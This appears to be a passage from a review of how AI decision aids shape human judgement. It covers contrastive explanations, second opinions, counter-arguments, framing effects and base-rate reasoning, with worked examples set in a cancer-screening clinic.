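The main result is that people who had seen predicted foils later did better without the AI than people who had seen unilateral explanations (p = 0.02), although the gap of 0.08 amounts to less than half a question out of five. The other two kinds of foil did not clearly beat unilateral explanations. The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable because the researchers removed participants who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but only from the groups with AI. This would tend to raise those groups' averages.

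During the task, contrastive explanations did not make people more accurate than unilateral ones. Participants without AI were right about 30% of the time. Any AI help improved accuracy greatly, but copying the AI every time would have made participants right 71% of the time. Participants shown a predicted foil followed wrong recommendations 58% of the time, the same rate as with unilateral explanations. When the AI was wrong, people with AI chose the best exercise in 14% of cases, compared with 29% for people without it.

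Buçinca and colleagues think the design of the AI's mistakes explains this. When the AI was meant to err, it recommended the wrong exercise that the lay model ranked highest, and the foil was the next most likely human mistake. Participants were therefore comparing two wrong answers, and the foil was the worse one. The AI's mistakes were also ones people were likely to make themselves. The experiment leaves open whether a foil reduces over-reliance when the foil is right and the AI is wrong, which is when a rival answer could help most.

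People who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to weigh evidence against one's own beliefs, gained most. With predicted foils, they later got 52% right, compared with 42% for those who scored low. How much people enjoyed hard thinking made no significant difference. How competent participants felt was unrelated to how much they had learned, so a clinic would have to test its doctors without the AI to find out whether they were learning.

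### Second opinions and devil's advocates

A simpler way to present a rival answer is to show someone else's opinion. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had people judge whether film reviews were positive or negative with an AI's help. In two experiments, with 428 and 516 participants, some people always saw a second opinion beside the AI's. They followed the AI less often both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their accuracy did not change significantly. It made no difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI.

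Lu and colleagues found that second opinions often disagreed with the AI when the AI was right. This is hard to avoid with a good AI. Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 reviews, a second adviser is right on 70, and their errors are unrelated. They would disagree on about 38 reviews, and the AI would be right on about 24 of those. Disagreement is a good reason to read the review again, but someone who still can't decide should side with the AI.

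In a third experiment with 336 people, some could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. The people who asked may already have been more careful, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of whole groups.

A devil's advocate argues against whatever answer is ahead. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a language model plays this part for groups choosing a job applicant. It is told to name the applicant the group favours, pick another who could rival them, and give strong reasons for the rival in at most 75 words. It may not invent facts about the applicants or say which qualities matter most. These limits would also suit an AI that challenges its own recommendation, since a made-up objection could do more harm than no objection.

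It is less clear whether such an advocate improves decisions. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), junior group members described its effect on the outcome as subtle. One said it had made them feel less alone in disagreeing, while another thought that if the outcome was the same either way, it was better to save the energy. The first person did benefit, but the advocate helped them with pressure from colleagues, which a doctor using an AI system alone doesn't face.

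### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023 that an AI should often make no recommendation. His evaluative AI shows the evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the choice to the user. At the clinic, the screen would show that an irregular edge counts for cancer and against a cyst, and do the same for every other feature, without a risk score. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach, which it calls "recommend and defend". Contrastive explanations belong to the usual approach because they still support the AI's choice.

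*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 290 people. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme connected some of them. One group had no AI, and another could explore evidence without a recommendation. The other three groups received recommendations, one with nothing added, one with an explanation and one with tools for exploring alternatives. The AI was right 70% of the time.

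The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell true themes from false ones from how much evidence they need before saying yes. If H is the share of true themes that someone accepts, F the share of false themes that they accept, and Z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then:

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Someone who accepts 69% of true themes and 31% of false ones has a sensitivity of about 1 and a threshold of 0. Someone who accepts 84% of true themes and 50% of false ones has the same sensitivity but a threshold of about −0.5. The second person tells true from false equally well but says yes more readily, so they make more false accusations if the task is to identify suspects.

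Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. The threshold fell by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation, and by 0.21 with tools for exploring alternatives. With evidence alone it fell by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Participants who had only the evidence took longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who had only a recommendation.

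Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias, but whether it is harmful depends on where the threshold ought to be. Without AI, people's threshold was about 1.16, which is very strict. If half the themes were true and both kinds of error were equally bad, the best threshold would be 0, and the recommendations would have moved people towards it. In a criminal investigation, where a false accusation may be much worse than a missed lead, the stricter threshold could be better. Evidence without a recommendation suits people whose standard is already sound, but in this experiment the extra 20 seconds did not lead to more right answers.

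One design in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) has the AI list the features that support and count against every possible answer. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose basing such systems on computational argumentation, a formal way of working out which claims survive the arguments against them. They imagine several AIs with different sources debating the hypotheses, but the paper is a research agenda and reports no trial.

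### Counter-arguments when trust is high

If a rival answer makes people reject right advice as well as wrong, it might help to show it only to people who are trusting the AI too much. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried this with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing fictional patients. In each of 30 cases, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, learned which answer was right, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

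In one condition, participants also saw one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong when their trust was above 8. GPT-4o wrote these counter-arguments to raise doubts without rejecting the answer. When trust was high, they reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. Showing them on every case helped less. When the AI overstated its confidence, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-arguments than with none, perhaps because they had stopped reading them closely.

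The researchers repeated the test with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which answered each question ten times and recommended its most frequent answer. If any attempt reached the other answer, the system could show that attempt's reasoning as a counter-argument. Over-reliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. An advantage of this method over asking for objections every time is that it produces no counter-argument when all ten attempts agree.

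These results are promising, but the groups were small, with 30 lay people or 20 doctors per condition. Counter-arguments may also have changed how often people reached high trust. If so, the decisions compared at high trust did not come from equivalent groups. A ten-second pause without a counter-argument also reduced over-reliance, so part of the benefit may come from slowing people down.

The method also depends on knowing how much people trust the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the history of right and wrong answers, but their best estimate correlated at only about 0.5 with the trust people reported. A clinic would probably have to ask its doctors how much they trust the AI. It would also often have to wait months to learn which diagnoses were right, whereas the study's participants found out at once.

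### Asking the AI whether it could be wrong

Chatbot users can ask for a rival answer themselves. Research has found that people improve their judgements by asking why they might be mistaken, and *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) applies this idea to language models. Hills asked ChatGPT-4o about choice overload, the idea that people choose less readily or are less satisfied when they have more options. It described the effect, its causes and the evidence for it. When he then asked "could you be wrong?", it added that the finding was disputed. An analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect of practically zero.

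The follow-up question also helped when ChatGPT was given a multiple-choice question about a disease that does not exist. ChatGPT first chose another answer even though "I don't know" was an option. After the follow-up, it said that the disease appeared to be fictional. Hills repeated each example more than ten times with consistent results and got similar results with models from three other companies.

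All of Hills's examples begin with a flawed or incomplete answer, so they don't show what happens when the first answer is right. If a model replies "yes, I could be wrong" every time, the reply doesn't help the user tell good answers from bad. Hills also studied only what the models wrote, not what people decided after reading it. Asking a model whether it could be wrong takes little effort and can bring up missing evidence, but users should judge that evidence on its merits and not treat the admission as a sign of error.

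### Choosing the foil

A designer who wants to show a rival answer has to choose its source. In a profession with written guidelines, the rival can be the answer they recommend. Without guidelines, a model can use past decisions to predict the usual answer, as in the exercise task, or use one doctor's past decisions to predict that doctor's answer. Buçinca and colleagues did not test a personal model, but they expect one to work better because the choices they collected from lay people varied widely. Randomly chosen rivals did fairly well in their experiment, probably because nearly every exercise suited the fictional person in some way. A random diagnosis would rarely fit the patient, so showing one would mostly waste a doctor's time.

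The right source for a foil also depends on the foil's purpose. To teach, it should be the mistake the user is likely to make, but to protect against the AI's errors, it should be the answer most likely to be right if the AI is wrong, which may be different. Suppose a calibrated AI gives a lump a 50% chance of being cancer, 35% of being a cyst and 15% of being scar tissue, and doctors at the clinic tend to mistake cancer for scar tissue. Contrasting cancer with scar tissue addresses their usual mistake. But when the lump isn't cancer, it is a cyst 70% of the time, and this contrast leaves cysts out.

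Even the better pair, cancer and a cyst, would leave out the true answer in 15% of such cases. The exercise experiment suggests that naming two answers can make them look like the only options. The screen should therefore keep the other diagnoses visible and let the doctor choose "neither". Buçinca and colleagues recommend showing contrastive explanations only when the AI is confident. That makes sense for teaching, but it removes the rival answer in uncertain cases, when a doctor most needs one. In those cases the screen could instead show the evidence for and against every plausible diagnosis.

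The hardest problem is that a contrastive explanation always gives at least one reason to prefer the AI's answer to the foil. If the AI is wrong, that reason supports a wrong answer, and a convincing comparison may make it more persuasive. This may have happened when the foil was the participant's own answer. Asking people to commit to an answer first has reduced over-reliance in other experiments, but here the AI then explained why their answer was inferior, and they followed its mistakes as often as the other participants did. People could also learn the AI's errors from an explanation that teaches well, a risk that Buçinca and colleagues raise but did not study.

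A designer can reduce this risk by always showing the features on which the foil is better, such as muscle building in Natalie's case, and by taking the reasons from a tested model instead of having a language model generate them. The clinic should then try the screen on old scans where the AI was wrong and the foil was right. If doctors keep fewer of their own correct answers with this screen than when they see only the AI's answer, the explanation is doing harm, even if they learn a lot from it.

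## Showing the same facts in a second wording

One remedy for the framing effect is to show the same fact in a second wording, such as "misses 20 of 100 cancers" beside "finds 80 of 100". A perfectly logical doctor would learn nothing from the second wording, since each figure follows from the other.

### The disease problem

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and taking a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group chose between letting 400 people die for certain and taking a one-third chance that nobody would die, with a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Both groups had the same two options, but 72% of the first group chose the certain one, compared with 22% of the second.

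The usual explanation is Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for less than the one before. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, shows how this produces the reversal. Suppose, for illustration, that saving *n* lives has a value of √*n* and losing *n* lives a value of −√*n*:

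| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | √200 = 14.1 | ⅓ × √600 = 8.2 |
| Lives lost | −√400 = −20 | ⅔ × −√600 = −16.3 |

The certain option has the higher value in the first row and the gamble in the second.

The effect has held up well. The psychologist David Mandel suspected that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would give the two wordings different meanings, but *Exactly* (Joe and Leif, 2013) repeated the experiment with precise wording and still found the effect. *To save or lose?* (2022) reports it in all 49 countries studied, with 102,830 participants. Kühberger puts the effect at about 0.6 standard deviations. In a meta-analysis of more than 40 similar studies, 63% of people chose the certain option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss. This 22-point gap is less than half the original one,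 but it still means the wording changed about one choice in five.

The figures on the clinic's screen involve no gamble. They are an example of attribute framing, which describes one feature of a thing in good or bad terms, such as calling beef "80% lean" or "20% fat". Kühberger finds less evidence for this effect, though most of it supports the effect. In one meta-analysis of food labels, the wording had a large effect on what people thought of the food (0.82 standard deviations) but almost none on what they intended to do (0.05). A doctor may likewise think better of an AI when told it "finds 80 of 100 cancers" than when told it "misses 20", but follow its advice no more often.

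### Gains, losses and relative risks

Suppose the clinic's AI recommends a preventive drug that lowers a woman's ten-year risk of breast cancer from 4 in 100 to 3 in 100. The screen could describe the benefit in at least five ways:

| Wording | Benefit of the drug |
|---|---|
| Loss | 3 women in 100 get cancer instead of 4 |
| Gain | 97 women in 100 stay free of cancer instead of 96 |
| Relative risk | (4 − 3) ÷ 4 = 25% lower |
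| Absolute risk | 4% − 3% = 1 percentage point lower |
| Number needed to treat | 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 women take the drug for one to avoid cancer |

Readers can work out either of the first two rows from the other. But the 25% reduction would also be true of a drug that lowered the risk from 40 in 100 to 30, or from 4 in 10,000 to 3, so adding the absolute figure gives readers a fact they could not get from the percentage alone. *Applying strategies from libertarian paternalism to decision making* describes a study in which patients chose between two equally effective drugs. Of these patients, 57% chose the drug whose benefit was given in relative terms, and 15% chose the one whose benefit was given in absolute terms.

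Gain and loss wordings also change medical choices. *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions* cites a review that pooled five comparisons, in which people preferred surgery about 1.5 times as often when they read survival rates as when they read death rates. Doctors show the same preference in studies of their own choices, so expertise is not a reliable protection. Kühberger finds that even skill with numbers makes little difference.

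### Frames that an AI adds

A language model that summarises a patient's history or a product review rewords it. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that the models they tested changed the sentiment of the source in an average of 26.42% of cases. People were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself.

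In an earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), another language model labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted how often the two labels differed. They differed 21.86% of the time on average in that version. Most changes were between neutral and one of the other labels. Summaries of product reviews, for instance, often turned praise into a neutral description. Complete reversals were rare, at no more than 2.2% in either direction for any model.

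For three of the four models, reviews became more positive about as often as more negative, so a general drift towards praise can't easily explain why people bought more. The models were small or old (one was GPT-3.5-turbo), so the rate may differ for current ones.

When a summary changes the sentiment of its source, it has usually also left facts out, which makes the change different from the framing effect in the disease problem. Kühberger, following the political scientist James Druckman, calls this emphasis framing. The two versions stress different facts, so it can be reasonable to react to them differently. Rewording the summary won't restore a complaint it omitted, so the reader needs the complaint itself or a link to the original text.

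The wording of a question can also affect the AI's answer. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports tests of a decision model called Jev, which returns a choice and a probability for each option. In one version of a task, Jev chose the certain option all 1,000 times, whether the question described gains or losses. But the probability it gave to the risky option was about 11 percentage points lower with the loss wording, the opposite of the usual human pattern. If a screen showed that probability as the AI's confidence, the doctor would mistake the effect of the wording for a change in the evidence. The clinic could put each question to its AI in both wordings and flag cases where the probabilities differ by more than a few points.

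### Framing after a tiring conversation

People may be more susceptible to framing after a mentally demanding conversation with a chatbot. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) reports a preregistered study with 1,648 participants. A chatbot asked some of them simple yes-or-no questions, for example about music. Others had to compare a series of artists, whose fees and ratings the chatbot described relative to those of earlier artists, and remember the last artist's details. Each participant then faced one of six decisions.

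Three of the decisions tested framing, with effects measured by Cohen's *h*, a scale for the gap between two percentages. In a version of the disease problem, the effect was much larger after the complex conversation (0.73) than after the simple one (0.21). In a choice between public transport and a car, mentioning the environment also had a larger effect after the complex conversation (0.57) than after the simple one (0.23). In the third decision, describing the distance to a restaurant in minutes rather than miles made no clear difference after either conversation.

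The other three tested status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option because it is the current one. Two showed a clear bias, but the complex conversation did not significantly strengthen it.

The evidence that mental effort increases framing effects is limited, because only the disease problem compared equivalent wordings. In the transport task, one group read about the environment and the other did not, so the groups had different information. Still, a chatbot that has just led someone through a long comparison could easily repeat the final options in both wordings.

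### Showing both wordings

In *Looking at Both Sides of the Coin*, Kreiner and Gamliel (2015) tested this remedy on 400 people, who judged beef described as 80% lean or 20% fat and a basketball player described as making 70% or missing 30% of his free throws. When people read only one figure, the positive wording raised their ratings by 0.93 standard deviations compared with the negative wording. When they read both figures, the difference fell to 0.16 and was not statistically significant. When the messages were spoken, the difference fell from 1.18 to 0.09, even though listeners could not go back and check what they had heard.

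Pictures can reduce framing effects too, but a chart often shows both outcomes where a sentence gives only one. In three experiments reported in *Is a picture worth a thousand words?*, Gamliel and Kreiner therefore separately varied whether people saw a picture and whether they saw one outcome or both. The results also favoured showing both outcomes, which a line of text can do as well as a chart.

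Showing both wordings has also worked for risky choices. When Druckman described the certain option in the disease problem as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", the framing effect disappeared. Kühberger points out that this description added a number as well as a word, so either could have removed the effect.

These experiments show that giving people both wordings largely removes the difference between seeing one and seeing the other, but not that people end up halfway between. The dissertation *Double Attribute Frames* tested labels with both wordings in a series of experiments and found a stable pattern that one explanation of wording effects had not predicted. Under that explanation, good words bring good things to mind and bad words bring bad ones, so a label with both should get a middling rating. The clinic should therefore check whether adding "misses 20 of 100" makes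 its doctors rely on the AI less than they should. It should also swap the order of the figures for half of the doctors, in case they give more weight to the first one.

Another remedy is to let people compare options side by side. For an experiment in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer offered 468 people a choice of three AI systems. The more accurate systems were harder to understand. Some participants saw accuracy rates of 75%, 85% and 95%, and others saw error rates of 25%, 15% and 5%. The wording affected how much they trusted the system they chose, but not which one they chose. This may be because each system was ten points from the next in either wording. A doctor who sees only one AI can't make this comparison.

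The clinic could also ask the doctor to restate the figure herself by typing how many cancers the AI misses. Kühberger cites research in which framing effects were smaller when people had to deliberate, so this might work. But unlike printing the second figure, it would take her time on every scan.

### "Right 8 times in 10" and "wrong 2 times in 10"

Designers also have to choose how to word an AI's accuracy. Hunsicker and colleagues cite an experiment in which people accepted more advice from an aid described as "correct in 8 out of 10 cases" than from one described as "incorrect in 2 out of 10". Their paper and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) both cite earlier work on a desert-survival task, in which people followed the AI most when they had no information about its accuracy. The two papers give conflicting accounts of whether the positive and negative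 wordings had different effects in that work.

In a larger test, Vicente and Matute asked 175 students to classify fictitious tissue samples by colour with the help of an AI. The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60 samples, all 10 of the same type. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The students then classified more samples without the AI.

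| What students read | Errors where the AI was wrong | Later errors on the same type, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing | 29% | 19% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors protects people better than stressing accuracy. The averages fit this conclusion, but the difference between the two wordings was not significant. Only the group that read "20% wrong" differed significantly from the group given no information, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for stating the error rate than for choosing one wording over the other. The "80% correct" wording also did not make the AI seem better. Students who read it later guessed that the AI had been wrong 35% of the time, compared with 27% among those who read "20% wrong".

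In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors on the samples the AI got wrong, from about 30% to 17%. In a third, people who had read such a warning still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without AI. The warnings might also have made people reject good advice, but the task could hardly have revealed this, because students in the first experiment correctly classified almost all the samples the AI got right, whatever they had read.

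He, Buijsman and their co-authors explained an AI's accuracy figure with familiar analogies. This made the figure easier to understand but did not improve reliance on the AI in loan decisions. They suspect participants overestimated their own ability.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the clinic's AI, whether it is worded as "right about 90 times in 100" or "wrong about 10 times in 100". Among 1,000 women, the AI correctly gives a high score to 8 with cancer and a low score to 891 without it. The doctor cannot learn from either wording that 99 of the other 101 results are false alarms. An AI that gave every woman a low score would be right 99 times in 100 while missing every cancer. It is more useful to tell the doctor that the AI misses 2 of 10 cancers and raises a false alarm for 99 of 990 healthy women.

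### Whoever picks the words steers the choice

Even when a screen shows both wordings, someone has chosen which figure comes first, which is in larger type and which facts to leave out. A critic can therefore object that no display is neutral, and that using two wordings only makes the way it steers readers look balanced. Some researchers accept this steering and want to use it well. *Applying strategies from libertarian paternalism to decision making* lists framing among the tools of libertarian paternalism, the idea behind nudges.

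One reply is that steering is a matter of degree, and designers can measure how much a display steers people by randomising its wording. Kreiner and Gamliel's results suggest that showing the favourable and unfavourable figures together removes most of the effect of the wording. This reply is weaker when the designer chooses which facts to show. A drug company that prints "25% lower risk" beside "75% of the risk remains" has shown two wordings but still hidden that the original risk was only 4 in 100. A rule could prevent this by requiring every display to give the absolute risk with and without the drug over the same period. Ideally, someone with no stake in the choice would set that rule.

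Another approach is to give everyone the same frame. *Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) proposes this for hiring, where applicants choose how to describe themselves and recruiters may respond to the wording. An AI would extract the facts from each CV and present them all in equally positive or negative terms. The shared frame would not be neutral, but applicants would no longer gain from choosing better words. The AI may introduce differences of its own, as the summarising models did, so a fixed template would be safer than free text.

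A designer might also steer doctors on purpose by showing only "misses 20 of 100" to those who trust the AI too much. This could be justified if the clinic has measured their over-reliance and tells them why it chose that wording. But the same wording could worsen the decisions of a colleague who already rejects good advice, so the clinic would have to choose the wording for each doctor. Pilli and Nallur had language models predict people's choices from their demographic details and their conversations with a chatbot. The predictions had mixed accuracy but reproduced the human framing effects. The researchers hope such predictions will help chatbots protect users from bias, but a seller's chatbot could use them to find the wording most likely to persuade each customer. An auditor can check a fixed template once, but would have to compare many conversations to notice wording tailored to each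 customer.

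## Showing base rates and other reference figures

A doctor who reads both "finds 80 of 100 cancers" and "misses 20 of 100" still can't tell how likely a woman with a high score is to have cancer. That also depends on how often the AI raises a false alarm and on how common cancer is among the women it scores. Reference figures supply such numbers from outside the case at hand. A screen can show at least five kinds:

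| Reference figure | Example on the clinic's screen | Error it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10 of 1,000 women screened have cancer | Base-rate neglect |
| Outcomes of similar past cases | 8 of 107 women with a high score had cancer | Mistaking the 80% detection rate for the woman's own risk |
| The AI's track record | The AI was right in 61 of 100 disagreements with a doctor | Over-reliance and under-reliance |
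| The doctor's own record | You were right on 85 of your last 100 scans | Overconfidence |
| The result of doing nothing | 75 of 100 patients recover without treatment | Crediting a treatment with recoveries that would have happened anyway |

The numbers in the last three rows are invented. The last row matters when an AI recommends a treatment. If 80 of 100 patients recover with the treatment and 75 of 100 recover without it, it helps only 5 in 100, though the 80 looks impressive alone. *Two base rates, two weights* (Shavit, 2026) reviews research since about 1980 in which people thought a cue predicted an outcome better when the outcome was common, and also overrated cues that occurred often. A screen should therefore show how many alarms the AI raised as well as how many were correct. "Found 18 cancers" sounds better than "found 6 cancers", but if the first AI raised 24 alarms and the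 second raised 8, their alarms are equally reliable, because 75% of each AI's alarms were correct.

### Bayes's rule in percentages and in counts

Bayes's rule combines the base rate with the AI's detection rate and false-alarm rate:

P(cancer | high score) = P(high score | cancer) × P(cancer) ÷ [P(high score | cancer) × P(cancer) + P(high score | healthy) × P(healthy)]

At the clinic this is 0.8 × 0.01 ÷ (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99), or 0.008 ÷ 0.107, which is about 7%.

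Natural frequencies give the same answer with less work. Among 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer and 99 of the 990 without it get a high score, so 8 of the 107 women with a high score have cancer. Nobody has to multiply by the base rate, because the count of 10 women with cancer already reflects it.

Counts lose this advantage if each group has its own round total. The frequencies "80 of 100 women with cancer" and "10 of 100 healthy women" leave out how rare cancer is. A doctor who adds the two counts and divides 80 by 90 would put the risk at 89%.

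### How many people natural frequencies help

In the best-known study, *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave 60 students 15 problems of this kind and accepted an answer only if the number was right and the student's notes showed a valid method. Students solved 16% of the problems stated in percentages and 46% of those stated in counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that physicians also reached the right answer 46% of the time with counts.

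Later studies found lower success rates. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, start from a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, in which only 24% of people solved such problems with natural frequencies (counts), compared with 4% with probabilities. Weber and colleagues found that many people converted the counts back into percentages, which made the calculation harder. They suspect this habit comes from school, where statistics lessons mostly use probabilities.

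The wording around the counts also matters. *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024) reports seven experiments with 4,909 adults from the general population. With the wording that earlier researchers had used, only 1% to 4% of people solved medical problems stated in natural frequencies. Clearer wording raised this to between 10% and 28%. The old text said, for example, that "12 of every 15 such women" would test positive. The new text named the group each time and introduced the false alarms with "In addition to those 12 women", which hinted that the reader should add the two numbers. Arithmetic was probably not the main obstacle, since 87% of the people in one experiment solved a separate arithmetic problem. In another experiment, only 4% of people solved the problem when the frequencies started from separate round numbers, even with the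 clearer wording, compared with 23% for natural frequencies.

Training in medicine or machine learning doesn't remove the difficulty. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight diagnostic problems stated in percentages. Between 65% and 93% of answers were wrong, depending on the problem. The physicians' scores, which also took confidence into account, were not significantly better than the students'. Mike and Hazzan (2022), in *Base rate neglect in computer science education*, asked people on machine-learning courses about an AI that detects every lion but also labels 5% of other animals as lions. If one photo in 1,000 contains a lion, a photo labelled "lion" has a 2% chance of showing one. In a first group, 39% chose the right answer from a list,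 and the most common wrong answer was 95%. In a second group, 50% got the lion question right and 58% solved a matching question stated in counts.

People in these experiments had to work out a probability, which a screen can do for them. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage included a version of the mammography problem that stated both necessary numbers, 103 positive results and 8 of them with cancer, but only 43% of students answered "8 of 103" or its equivalent. The clinic should therefore print the finished sentence, "of 107 women with a high score, 8 have cancer", instead of leaving doctors to put it together. Because the experiments tested calculation, they can't show whether doctors who read that sentence also make better decisions.

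The clinic also can't find out which format people understand better by asking which one they prefer. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody interpreted the results correctly when they came as percentages, compared with almost 30% when they came as natural frequencies. Yet people rated the two formats about equally useful.

### Icon arrays, trees and practice

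An icon array shows a group of people as symbols, one per person, with colour marking those affected. It is meant to counter denominator neglect, such as noticing the 8 women with cancer but forgetting that they are 8 out of 107. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, a review of three decades of research, reports that studies link some visualizations with correct answers, most notably icon arrays. In one study it describes, icon arrays worked much better than unit squares, which show proportions as areas.

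The arrangement of the icons probably matters as much as the icons themselves. *Previous beliefs affect Bayesian reasoning in conditions fostering gist comprehension* reports three studies in which people estimated risks more accurately from icons than from counts in a text. The pictures put a frame around the group the question was about, and other layouts have worked less well. For the clinic, the picture would have a frame around the 107 women with a high score, with 8 of them coloured. If it showed all 1,000 women, the doctor would have to find the 107 first.

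A tree diagram does something similar by splitting the 1,000 women into ill and healthy, then splitting each group by score. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 6% of answers were correct with percentages in a text and 22% with percentages in a tree. With natural frequencies, 42% were correct with a text and 60% with a tree. A correct answer took about three minutes with the frequency tree and about ten with percentages in a text. Even three minutes is too long for a busy clinic, so a tree is better suited to training than to the screen.

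Practice may improve people's use of base rates as much as pictures do. Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026), in *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, had 256 lay people solve screening problems in natural frequencies. One group practised on plain text. The others also learned after each practice problem whether they had been right, and saw either highlighted text or a 32-second animation of icons. Depending on the group, 31% to 49% of answers were right before practice and 54% to 74% immediately afterwards. Most of the gain remained eight to ten days later. Neither highlighting nor animation gave a consistent advantage over plain text. The tests after practice reused the four problems from the first test, so some of the gain may come from familiarity, though people also improved on a related question they had not practised.

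### A probability that already contains the base rate

All of this applies to an AI that outputs a category, such as "high". Many AIs instead give a probability, which already accounts for the base rate if it is calibrated. A reader who has learned not to neglect base rates may then adjust for the base rate a second time.

The mistake is easiest to see in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. In odds, Bayes's rule becomes a single multiplication:

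odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among the ill than among the healthy. For a high score at the clinic, it is 80% ÷ 10%, or 8. Multiplying the odds before the scan, 10 to 990, by 8 gives odds of 80 to 990 afterwards, or 8 to 99. This again means that 8 in 107 women with a high score are ill.

Suppose a calibrated AI is used in a clinic where 20% of patients have a disease, which is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The AI gives one patient a 70% probability of having the disease, or odds of 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33. It reached these odds by multiplying 0.25 by a likelihood ratio of 9.33. A doctor who sees "70%" beside "20% of patients have this disease" may think she has to combine the two. She would then multiply 2.33 by 0.25 and get odds of 0.58, or a probability of 37%. The correct probability is still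 70%, because the AI had already included the base rate.

People who underuse base rates would only partly double-count the rate. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) reports an experiment in which people gave the base rate on average about 45% of its proper weight. In the usual model of base-rate neglect, this weight is an exponent on the base-rate odds. A doctor who applied the 20% rate a second time with that weight would reach odds of 2.33 × 0.25^0.45, or 1.25, which is a 56% risk. With the screening AI's category, where the rate does belong in the calculation, the same weight would lead her to estimate a 50% risk instead of 7%. These figures are illustrations, not predictions for any one doctor. Only 12% of the answers in the experiment matched Bayes's rule, and more than half lay outside the range between Bayes's rule and complete neglect.

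A clinic can still print the base rate beside a calibrated probability if the label makes clear that the base rate is only a comparison, for example "average patient 20%, this patient 70% (average already included)". Odds are a poor format for the display. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) found that 36% of 329 students could work out the meaning of one positive test from natural frequencies, but only 22% could from odds.

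### An AI built where the disease was more common

The opposite error is to leave the AI's probability unadjusted when it is based on the wrong base rate. Hefter and colleagues use a German example to show how much the base rate matters. A rapid Covid test detects 80% of infections and gives 2% of healthy people a false positive. If 5 in 10,000 people are infected, 2.0% of positive results are correct, compared with 81.6% if 1,000 in 10,000 are infected.

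Developers often train an AI on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, because a random sample would contain few ill ones. Suppose an AI learned from data in which 50% were ill, and now works where 5% are. If its probabilities were calibrated on the training data and nobody adjusts them, they are far too high. The correction replaces the old base rate with the new one:

corrected odds = AI's odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

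A probability of 70% is odds of 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33. The old base rate of 50% is odds of 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, and the new base rate of 5% is odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053. The corrected odds are 2.33 × 0.053 ÷ 1 = 0.12, which is a probability of 11%.

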